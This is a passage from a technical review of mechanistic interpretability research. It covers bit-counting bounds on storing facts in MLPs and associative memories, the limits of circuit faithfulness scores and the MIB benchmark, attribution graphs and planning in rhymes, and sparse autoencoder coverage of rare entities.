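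*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* extends the comparison to 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Besides the high scores for word forms on GPT-J, it reports that the maps often rank the complete form of a word above its bare stem, so they do more than copy the beginning of the word. Results in other languages were weaker. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the maps agreed with Llama-7b 68 percent of the time, or 56 percent without the offset. For the colours of things, removing the offset reduced agreement from 70 to 19 percent. The study didn't test whether edits based on these maps change the model's output.

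Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also fitted word forms exactly and facts about the world less well, but that difference needs another interpretation. They looked for two matrices, $L$ and $R$, such that $Le_1 + Re_2$ is zero for the vectors of related words and clearly nonzero for those of unrelated words. The error was 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations and 0.81 to 0.92 for semantic relations such as part and whole.

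Some of this difference follows from the algebra, whatever the model has learned. Suppose a dataset pairs India with both Hindi and English, and Australia with English only. Then

$$L\,e_{\text{Australia}} + R\,e_{\text{Hindi}} = (L\,e_{\text{Australia}} + R\,e_{\text{English}}) + (L\,e_{\text{India}} + R\,e_{\text{Hindi}}) - (L\,e_{\text{India}} + R\,e_{\text{English}}).$$

If all three brackets on the right are zero, the left side is zero too, so the map must also pair Australia with Hindi. No relation that overlaps in this way can be fit exactly, even if it has only a handful of answers. The encyclopedic errors are therefore weak evidence about range size.

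Whether a good linear map for superlatives counts as a decomposition is also debatable. It predicts the output for new adjectives, which a table couldn't, but it doesn't explain the steps inside the operation.

### Why more possible answers add so little

Doubling the number of names in GPT-2's vocabulary would hardly change the account of how it predicts "Mary". Each new name would need its own token vector, but the heads could copy it in the same way. These vectors distinguish one name from another, and researchers take them as given when they explain a circuit. Addition can be described even more briefly, because a formula also gives each number's position on the circle. Word forms fall in between, because some, like "smallest", follow a pattern, while others, like "best", have to be stored.

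These successes show that a large range doesn't always prevent decomposition, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of large-range mechanisms researchers could decompose. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it has an interpretable solution, and modular addition is a toy problem that suits mathematical analysis.

They also suggest why the CEO relation is different. If the prompt includes the name of a company's CEO, the model can find the name there and copy it, but if the prompt contains only the question, the model has to get the name from its weights. The set of possible answers is the same in both cases, so comparing the two mechanisms in one model would be a direct way to separate the effect of range size from the effect of having to retrieve the answer from the weights.

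## How many bits a mapping costs to store and to explain

To recall who runs a given company, a network has to store that fact in its parameters. Counting the bits this takes shows how much the number of possible outputs should matter. The count also offers an explanation for both sets of counterexamples, the three-sport lookup that was hard to decompose and the copying circuits that were not.

### Counting the possible tables

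Suppose a mapping has $K$ inputs and $V$ possible outputs, and no rule connects them. The first input can go with any of the $V$ outputs, and so can each of the others, so there are $V^K$ possible mappings. Since $n$ bits can distinguish only $2^n$ cases, a network that can hold any of these mappings needs at least

$$\log_2 V^K = K \log_2 V$$

bits. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues give this argument in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, a blog post from Stanford's Hazy Research group. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the cost, while doubling the number of outputs adds only one bit per input.

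A table that assigns each of 1,500 athletes one of 3 sports takes about 2,380 bits, and one that assigns each of 300 companies one of 300 possible CEOs takes about 2,470. The second table has a hundred times as many possible answers but needs only 4 percent more bits, because it has a fifth as many inputs.

| Inputs | 3 possible outputs | 300 possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 475 bits | 2,470 bits |
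| 1,500 | 2,380 bits | 12,340 bits |

Regularities in the mapping lower these figures. If each company has a different CEO, there are only 300! possible mappings, which reduces the CEO table to about 2,040 bits. If some answers are more common than others, the effective number of outputs replaces $V$. Clues in the input also lower the figures, though sometimes only slightly. The probe that correctly predicted 50 percent of sports before Pythia's lookup layers would save only about 130 of the 2,380 bits, assuming that the three sports are equally common and the probe's errors are evenly spread.

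Copying a name from the prompt, by contrast, follows a rule that costs the same number of bits however many names the model knows.

Under the bound, storing a capital takes 4.6 bits and storing a CEO takes 8.2, less than twice as many. But the information that a linear relational embedding (LRE) conveyed on GPT-J fell about twentyfold from capitals to CEOs. The extra storage needed for an answer from a larger range is much too small to account for that drop.

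### How much one matrix can hold

The simplest device for storing such a table is an associative memory, which Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace back to neural models from 1972. It keeps pairs of vectors in a single matrix. If $e_i$ is the vector for input $i$ and $u_i$ is the vector for its answer, the classic recipe is

$$W = \sum_i u_i e_i^{\top}.$$

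Multiplying $W$ by $e_j$ gives mostly $u_j$, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the other pairs add some noise. Retrieval succeeds if the correct answer still gets the highest score. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) applied this idea to transformers and proved that a one-layer model can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of parameters.

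Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how much the best possible matrix can hold when each of $p$ inputs has its own answer. Their analysis shows why the number of answers enters as a logarithm. The correct answer has to outscore $p-1$ rivals. If the rivals' scores are random with a standard deviation of 1, the highest is about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$, which is 3.4 for 300 answers and 4.7 for 50,000. Adding rivals therefore raises the bar very slowly. For large $d \times d$ matrices, the limit is

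$$p \ln p = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2.$$

The classic recipe reaches only a quarter of this value of $p \ln p$, because its correct scores vary widely and some fall below the threshold. The best matrix puts nearly all of them just above it. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the limit for a version of the problem in which every input has its own set of rivals, and Barnfield and colleagues proved it for the original version.

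GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a matrix the size of its LREs could hold about 630,000 random pairs. The formula assumes random vectors, which real names don't have, but the dataset's 298 companies are so far below that limit that lack of room can't be why LREs fail on CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues estimate each LRE from eight companies, then use it to predict the CEOs of the others. A matrix fitted to all 298 pairs could get every one right, but it would only store the table in another form.

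Perpendicular answer vectors would remove the noise, but only $d$ of them fit in $d$ dimensions. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) notes that random, overlapping vectors let a network store nearly as many facts as it has parameters, while perpendicular ones fall short of the best capacity. Efficient storage therefore favours mixing many facts in the same weights, which makes it harder to find one fact by looking at individual weights.

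### Lookup layers and similar names

Transformers seem to store many facts in their MLP layers. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built such layers by hand to see how close they could get to the bound. In their construction, an encoder turns each input vector into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into a full output vector.

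For each number in the code, the encoder sets about half of its weights at random, which makes the result a linear function of the remaining weights. Solving a system with one equation per fact then gives the right values, using about $2K$ parameters per number. The code can be short because the output vector only has to score higher with the right answer than with any other, and a random projection preserves such comparisons in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log V$. The whole layer therefore needs on the order of $K \log V$ parameters, which matches the bound if the answer vectors are well spread out and each parameter holds a constant number of bits. MLPs trained by gradient descent need about one-twentieth as many parameters, but their size grows at the same rate.

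Dugan and colleagues measure how well spread out the answer vectors are with a quantity they call decodability:

$$\rho = \max_{u_1,\dots,u_V}\ \min_{i \neq j}\ \frac{\langle v_i - v_j,\, u_i\rangle}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_i - v_j\|}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of answer $i$, and $u_i$ is the layer's output when $i$ is correct. The numerator is the amount by which the right answer outscores a wrong one, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Decodability is the smallest of these margins when the outputs are chosen to make that smallest margin as large as possible. The construction needs about $K \log V / \rho^2$ parameters.

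With the number of facts held constant, decodability predicted the size of both hand-built and trained MLPs with an $R^2$ above 0.97. A more common measure, the largest similarity between any two answer vectors, predicted size much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.44 for hand-built MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones.

Two ranges of equal size can therefore need very different numbers of bits. A range of similar names might need many, but not because of similarity alone. The formula uses only differences between vectors, so whatever all the names have in common drops out, and it divides by distance, so closeness alone doesn't lower $\rho$. An answer is hard to single out when other answers surround it, because no direction then ranks it above all of them.

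As an idealised example, suppose the vector for a full name is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and that these first-name and surname vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If many people share each first name and each surname, $\rho$ is about 0.5, compared with 0.71 if every person had an unrelated vector. This sharing doubles $1/\rho^2$ and the number of parameters per fact. To double the parameters per fact by adding unrelated names instead, a range of 300 names would have to grow to 90,000. The way names share parts could therefore matter more than the number of names.

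Whether this happens in language models is unknown. Dugan and colleagues lowered decodability by stretching random vectors and didn't measure decodability for real names. Rescaling the stretched vectors so that all directions varied equally removed the penalty and made the hand-built layers up to 32 times smaller, but the rescaled layers were harder for a transformer to use.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses a different construction, explains this problem and extends the analysis to inputs. Attention passes on a slightly wrong version of the input vector, so the right answer has to outscore the others by a clear margin. Crowded inputs and crowded answers both reduce this margin, and it shrinks further when the inputs that interfere with each other also have easily confused answers. The predicted margins fitted the measured ones with an $R^2$ of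 at least 0.95. If this carries over to language models, similar company names or similar CEO names could increase the number of bits needed to store the CEO lookup.

### Fewer answers, same number of facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, the smallest models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the two bits that earlier studies found in larger models.

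A separate experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. Across that range, $K$ stays the same but $V$ shrinks by a factor of 96, so the bound falls by half, from about 121,000 to 61,000 bits. By the paper's formula for counting parameters, the smallest model shrank by 40 percent, from about 56,000 parameters to 34,000. This is roughly what a logarithm predicts, although the number of relations also changed, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of range size.

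Where the models stored their facts also varied with the number of entities. In the model with 9,216 entities, each vector had only six numbers, but the vectors accounted for 99 percent of all parameters. With 96 entities, each vector needed 45 numbers, and about three quarters of the parameters were in the attention and MLP layers. The location matters to researchers because these layers may be much easier to understand if the facts are stored elsewhere.

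### A readable selector and an opaque table

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a construction in which each subject has a vector made up of blocks, one per relation, and each block holds a code for the answer. With $R$ relations and $N$ subjects, a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, is long enough to distinguish the answers, so the length of the vectors only has to grow in proportion to $R \log N$.

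When a question asks about one relation, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from the magnitude of every entry in the other blocks. No entry has a magnitude above 1, so a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, sets these blocks to zero and leaves only the code for the requested answer. (Positive and negative entries go through separate neurons.) All the facts, about 786,000 bits for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, are in the subject vectors rather than in this selector.

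Trained networks learned a more compact version, in which the answers share the same numbers instead of occupying separate blocks. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough for 16 relations, where the construction would use 1,153. When the subject vectors were frozen at random values, the network had to store the facts elsewhere and needed vectors of 512 numbers.

To test whether the MLP worked as a selector, the researchers froze it after training and replaced every fact with a new random one. They then wrote the new facts into the subject vectors, using linear maps fitted to the old facts. The network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without retraining. Networks trained with frozen subject vectors scored near chance on the same test.

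With vectors of 48 numbers, which were too small, the networks' accuracy was 59 percent, and 84 percent of their errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. If the wrong answers were random, only 0.4 percent would be of this kind.

A mechanism with 4,096 possible outputs can therefore split into a selector that takes a few sentences to describe and a table of subject vectors. Linear maps can read the table, but no rule predicts its contents, because the facts are random. A similar split is possible when the MLP holds the table. Garcia and colleagues edited 10 percent of the facts about books and authors in a one-layer transformer by replacing its whole MLP. The edits scored 0.999 out of 1 on a combined measure of success, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. The model's perplexity on other text rose by only 2 percent.

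The evidence from pretrained models is more limited. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained linear probes on five language models, using 42 relations about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. It scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores that are 1 when the correct token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, this average ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. For people, it was only 0.44 at the input vectors, so the early and middle layers fill in much of the table. The selector may be readable in these models too, but the process that fills in the table would still be a closed box, as in the three-sport study.

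These probes also don't show that later layers select answers the way the small networks do, since the researchers didn't try replacing facts in the pretrained models. They provide little evidence about the hardest relations either. The prompt for generating the dataset asked for the names of people's fathers, mothers and spouses, but the final list of relations omits all three. The list includes company founders and film directors, but the main results are averages over whole categories.

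### From storage to explanation

The counting argument also applies to any explanation that has to predict every output, because such an explanation stores the mapping. No method can explain every arbitrary mapping in fewer than $K \log_2 V$ bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions to give each mapping its own. This bound quantifies Google DeepMind's argument about pure memorisation. However well researchers understand Pythia's neurons, a complete account of the sports table has to include about 2,380 bits of answers, minus whatever can be inferred from the names.

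A table of 2,380 bits takes up only about 300 bytes, the length of a short paragraph. At two bits per parameter, about 1,200 parameters could hold all of it. The Google DeepMind team already had the list of answers but couldn't explain how five layers with about 50,000 neurons produce it. The difficulty seems to come from how the network spreads the table over weights it also uses for other tasks, which the bound doesn't measure.

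A mapping with a short rule can also be hard to explain. Multiplication modulo a prime takes one line to define, but the networks that learned it looked impossible to decompose until someone reordered the numbers. A telephone directory contains far more information than the sports table, yet it is easy to understand. The number of bits sets a minimum length for a complete explanation, but it is a poor predictor of how hard that explanation is to find or understand.

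Many mappings combine a rule with exceptions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nouns have irregular plurals and each plural is one of 1,000 possible words. A full table takes about 10,000 bits. With the rule "add s", identifying the exceptions takes about 280 bits and listing their plurals takes 500, for a total of under 800 bits plus the rule. An explanation that only has to be right for 95 percent of these nouns needs just the rule.

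A short description of the facts may still be a wrong explanation of the network. Basareh and colleagues also trained transformers on symmetric facts, where "A is B's sibling" implies "B is A's sibling", so half of the facts follow from the other half. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks needed vectors as large as those for random facts, and smaller vectors were enough only after more thorough tuning. A network can apparently store a regular mapping as if it were arbitrary, without using the rule that makes the facts short to describe.

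Some formulas describe a network exactly and still explain little. Garcia and colleagues prove that, given enough examples $x_1, \dots, x_F$, an MLP's output for any input $z$ can take the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} s(x_i, z)\,\mathrm{MLP}(x_i),$$

where $s$ measures how similar two inputs are after the MLP's first step. This sounds like an account of memory, in which the layer compares the input with every stored example and blends their answers. But the identity also holds for an MLP that computes a rule, so it isn't evidence that a trained layer works as a lookup table. It also has one term per example, which makes it no shorter than a table.

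For a fixed list of companies, anyone can recover the table by asking the model about each one. This stops working when the domain is all possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, so even a mechanism that outputs only yes or no would need about $10^{94}$ bits to store an arbitrary answer for each, which is more than any network can hold. A network's behaviour on most prompts must therefore follow from something far shorter than a table, although people may not be able to understand it.

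## What circuit methods are built and tested to explain

Researchers have explained name copying and addition in more detail than almost anything else language models do, but they have also studied these tasks far more than most others. Their successes and failures may therefore partly reflect which tasks they chose and how they scored the results. Most circuit methods need a prompt with one short correct answer and a specific wrong answer to compare it with. Multiple-choice questions and short copying tasks meet this condition, but most of what people ask language models to write doesn't.

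### Scoring the difference between two answers

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Activation patching also needs a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The usual score is the difference between the two logits:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

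Suppose $m$ is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual one. If copying one head's activation from the second prompt into the first lowers $m$ from 3 to 1, that head accounts for a third of the gap. To test a whole circuit, the researcher leaves the circuit alone and gives every other component its activation from the counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is then 2.4, the circuit's score is

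$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} = \frac{2.4 + 3}{3 + 3} = 0.9,$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Circuit researchers call this ratio faithfulness, although it measures how much of a preference survives and not how often two outputs match.

The logit difference is useful because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, which separates the choice between "Mary" and "John" from whatever makes the model expect a name. But if the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15, "John" 12 and "the" 13, and the circuit gives them 11, 8 and 14, the difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in both. The circuit's faithfulness is then a perfect 1, even though its output would be "the".

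The problem gets worse when there are hundreds of possible answers. If a circuit for company CEOs ranked the right person above a randomly chosen rival 95 percent of the time, an average of 14 wrong names out of 287 CEOs would still score higher than the right one. And if the two people being compared are both called John, their names may start with the same token. Then $m$ is zero and there is no difference for patching to measure.

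Researchers can use other scores, such as the divergence between the full output distributions of the circuit and the model. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) used a similar score on ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They started at the output and repeatedly added the largest incoming contribution, then measured how closely the resulting subgraph reproduced the probabilities of all tokens. About 0.1 percent of the connections, or roughly 5,000 for a 100-token input, was enough to recover the most likely token. Recovering 40 to 60 percent of the probability took about 1 percent of the connections, and going further took about ten times as many.

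A score based on the top answer can therefore be high even when the subgraph leaves out most of the computation behind the rest of the distribution. Kervadec and colleagues also found that subgraphs had to be larger when the predicted word was rarer and when the model was less certain, although the average correlation with uncertainty was only 0.22. This is weak evidence about range size, because a model can be almost certain of its answer to each prompt even when there are many possible answers across prompts, such as the names of the people who run 287 companies. The method also selects connections by their magnitude, which doesn't guarantee that they matter causally.

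### The tasks in the standard benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tasks. They chose the indirect object task (the one about Mary and John) and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had studied them less. One kind asks about the colour of an object described in the prompt. The other comes from ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenging part.

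The benchmark's main measure of how closely circuits match the model is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections. Zero is perfect, and random circuits score about 0.7. Small circuits have little weight in this measure. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included 5 percent of the connections, and everything after that, would still score 0.05 or better.

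*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from a competition on the same tasks. The table gives the best score any method achieved, first across all models tested and then for Llama-3.1 8B, the only model with results on every task.

| Task | Possible answers | Answer length | Best CMD, all models | Best CMD, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
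| Indirect object | Many names, two per prompt | One token | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | About 200 sums | One token | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | Four options | One token | 0.04–0.09 | 0.09 |
| ARC, easy | Four options | One token | 0.03–0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenging | Four options | One token | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On Llama, the tasks with the most possible answers have the best scores, which is the opposite of what the range-size conjecture predicts. But the benchmark can't test the conjecture properly, because its score compares only two answers on every task. The tasks also differ in other ways. The science questions require knowledge of the world, and the colour questions have only 110 training examples, compared with 10,000 for the indirect object task.

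Answer length can't explain the differences either, since every answer is one token. This is partly by design, as Mueller and colleagues used only names that are single tokens in all their models and left two models out of the arithmetic circuits because those models split numbers into digits.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find a given variable inside a model. For example, they look for the directions that encode which country a city is in, replace that part of the activation with the one for another city, and check whether the model's answers change as expected. The best method scored 83 to 85 percent for a city's continent but only 64 to 67 percent for its country. Half of the test cases require the answer to stay the same, so doing nothing would score about 50 percent. The method beat that baseline by about 33 to 35 points for continent and 14 to 17 points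 for country.

This fits the range-size conjecture, since there are far more countries than continents. But a country largely determines both the continent and the main language, so it may be harder to change without disturbing the other two. The arithmetic results are evidence against the conjecture. The variable for whether to carry a one in addition has only two possible values, but the best method for finding it scored 65 percent on Llama, and no method did better than chance on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable at all.

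Later work has mostly kept to similar tasks. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) tests a new method on indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions. *CircuitKIT* (2026) says circuit discovery has largely been limited to a few standard tasks because pairs of prompts are hard to construct, and offers templates that build pairs from users' own question-and-answer data. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components but not whether anyone can explain what they do, and introduces a benchmark for such explanations.

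### One circuit can contain several mechanisms

A high score on a task doesn't show that researchers have found one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks in one dataset and ran standard circuit discovery on it. One mixture combined addition with questions about which object is in which box. On Llama-3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently.

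A single circuit found from the mixture nevertheless scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the specialised circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.60 for the specialised circuit. Of the single circuit's connections, 28 percent appeared in both specialised circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the box circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The method had merged two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not show this.

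The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as using three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs the circuits transferred both ways, in 86 only one way, and in 7 neither way. One circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

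One-way transfer is ambiguous, since one variant's mechanism may include the other's. The totals also depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In the task of continuing repeated sequences, all nine pairs transferred both ways.

Circuits for different variants can share most of their connections and still fail on each other's examples. The median overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.45 for the pairs that didn't transfer at all and about 0.55 for the others. For circuits of equal size, these overlaps mean that about 62 and 71 percent of each circuit's connections are shared.

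Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. Their method records which connections matter for each example, clusters examples with similar records, and finds one circuit per cluster. It cleanly separated mixed tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. For the other pairs, its circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

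A good circuit score for a relation with hundreds of answers could come from many narrow mechanisms added together. If so, counting the tasks with good scores would overstate how well researchers understand the model.

### Tracing one token back through features

Attribution graphs trace one output token on one prompt back to the words that led to it, and they don't need a dataset of paired prompts. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with features from a cross-layer transcoder. This network works like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that its features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million features, the replacement version of their 18-layer model produced the same top token as the original in about half of the test cases. These cases were fairly demanding because they excluded tokens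 that the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

To study a particular prompt, they correct the remaining differences by adding error terms, and they hold attention patterns fixed at the values from the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is also linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

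where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. Starting from the output token, they calculate these effects backwards and remove the features and connections that contribute least. By default this cuts the number of features about tenfold and the amount of behaviour explained by 20 percent. A graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand.

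Some of the clearest graphs explain outputs chosen from a very large range of possibilities. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model finishes the invented acronym with "DAG". The graph has a separate path for each of the three remaining words, running from the word to features that promote its first letter. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. To find the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

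One of the clearest failures, by contrast, occurs on a question with three options. Asked what year World War II ended, Haiku chooses "(B) 1945". The graph mostly shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks that token as belonging to the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified the correct option, because that step depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method takes attention patterns as given. For the same reason, the graphs are uninformative about induction heads, which older methods explain well. Researchers have since extended the graphs to trace the sources of attention patterns.

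Error terms are a separate problem. They stand for whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, about 80 percent of the input to the important nodes came from features or prompt tokens and the rest from errors. A stricter measure, which counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, gave 61 percent. In the graph for a malware request written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

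Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough and depends on their own judgement and choice of prompts. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### From one word to a whole line

The best-known graph about longer text also starts from a single token. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but changing them at later positions had no effect.

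This shows that a model can decide on a word several words before writing it, and that researchers can find that decision without explaining every token in between. Finding it worked partly because the plan was a single word, which a feature can represent. Lindsey and colleagues found the features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

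*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word in advance and that representation influences the tokens leading up to the word. A feature for the future word is not enough by itself, because the model could be selecting each word as it goes while its activations happen to contain information about likely rhymes.

Results on other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both for rhymes and for answers to questions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word. In larger models, the probes did well at the line break, and better there than within the second line. However, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced up to 100 rhyming words per model and concluded that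 the models began the second line with little planning. In Qwen-3 14B, features for approaching the end of a line became active only about halfway through the line. The probe and tracing results are compatible if probes can read the rhyme at the line break but the model makes little use of it until later.

### Methods for sentences and reasoning traces

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do handle long outputs, but they trace the output to earlier text and not to components inside the model. The simplest change is to score a whole answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the joint log-probability of all $K$ tokens in a span:

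$$g = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log P(x_{T+k} \mid x_{<T+k}).$$

Here $x_T$ is the first token of the span, and each term is the log-probability of one token given everything before it. For a CEO's name, the sum would include terms for both the first name and the surname. HETA still outperformed competing methods on such spans, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to their length.

Circuit discovery could use a similar sum to compare two full names. The sum would be much less useful for an essay, because thousands of wordings would be equally good. A circuit might preserve the essay's argument but give a low probability to the exact words the model wrote. Researchers would also have to choose a second essay for the comparison.

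Reasoning traces add another difficulty, because a word in the question may affect the answer only through text the model has written in between. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which adds up attributions over a span of output, then follows them back through the intermediate text for a limited number of steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) calculates how much each generated token depends on every earlier token and averages these values to get links between sentences. Averaging makes long traces readable but can hide a crucial detail. If one number in a 20-token sentence affects one number in another 20-token sentence, the average divides that effect by 400.

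*Tokengeist* (2026) works with whole turns in conversations between AI agents. Starting from one turn, it finds the earlier turns that contributed most, then does the same for each of those. It keeps a turn if its score is a large enough fraction of the highest score, because scores are usually small and aren't comparable across the conversation.

These methods can help an investigator find the message that led an agent to a bad decision. They don't explain how the model got from that message to the decision, so they increase coverage of behaviours without adding much to coverage of mechanisms.

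### Untested tasks and failed tests

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) shows why it is risky to treat even a failed test as a fact about the model. The paper looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On astronomy questions, a leading method needed about 26 percent of all connections before its circuits did better than randomly chosen ones. That result alone does not establish that realistic questions involve too much of the model for a small circuit to explain.

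Wu and Barez then noticed, on a simpler task, that circuits found from paraphrases of a prompt sometimes worked on the original prompt when its own circuit didn't. They built a search that generates several candidate circuits and keeps the best. Circuits found this way, with only 1.3 percent of the connections, recovered about 60 percent of the model's performance on an MMLU question. Choosing the best of several candidates may favour lucky ones, but much of the original failure clearly came from the search method.

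The score was also unreliable. On one question, the model slightly favoured the wrong options, by 0.04, and on the corrupted version it favoured them by 0.16. A circuit that favoured the right option by 0.10 got a faithfulness of about 2.2, because the formula divides by the small gap between 0.04 and 0.16. Wu and Barez replaced this score with one that penalises departures from the model in either direction, and the same circuit scored zero.

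Open-ended writing has rarely had even this much testing. Circuit researchers have mostly avoided it because it doesn't supply pairs of prompts with two short answers, and that is little evidence of whether the mechanisms behind it are simple. There is some reason for pessimism, since Kervadec and colleagues needed much larger subgraphs to reproduce a full distribution than to reproduce its top token, and good writing may depend on more than the top token. Explaining every token of a 400-token reply would also take 400 attribution graphs.

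The lack of circuits for essays or conversations means that success rates on the standard tasks don't measure coverage of everything a model does. It isn't evidence that a large range of possible outputs makes essays or conversations impossible to explain. The estimate of one prompt in four comes from more varied prompts than the benchmark's, but to measure coverage, researchers would have to draw prompts at random from ordinary use and count the failures too.

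## Which entities have their own feature or neuron

An attribution graph can show Texas as a step toward "Austin" only if the learned dictionary has a feature for Texas. Many entities have no such feature. Engineers fix the number of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before training it, and those features have to cover people, places and products as well as grammar, code and everything else the model represents. A very large set of entities could therefore be hard for an SAE to cover, even if the model handles them all with the same mechanism, such as name copying.

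Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why rare concepts go missing first. In their simplest model, concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and is either on or off. If the SAE has no feature for the concept, each appearance adds 1 to the training loss. If it has one, each appearance adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A feature for concept $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by

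$$p_i(1-\lambda),$$

and the best use of $N$ features is one for each of the $N$ most frequent concepts. The number of similar concepts doesn't appear in this formula, so a rare member of a small category should go missing as easily as an equally rare member of a large one. The model assumes that different concepts never overlap in the activations, which isn't true of real networks.

### The London boroughs test

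In the best-known measurement of this kind of coverage, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. To look for a concept, they ran a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet described what each feature responds to, and a human rater judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept.

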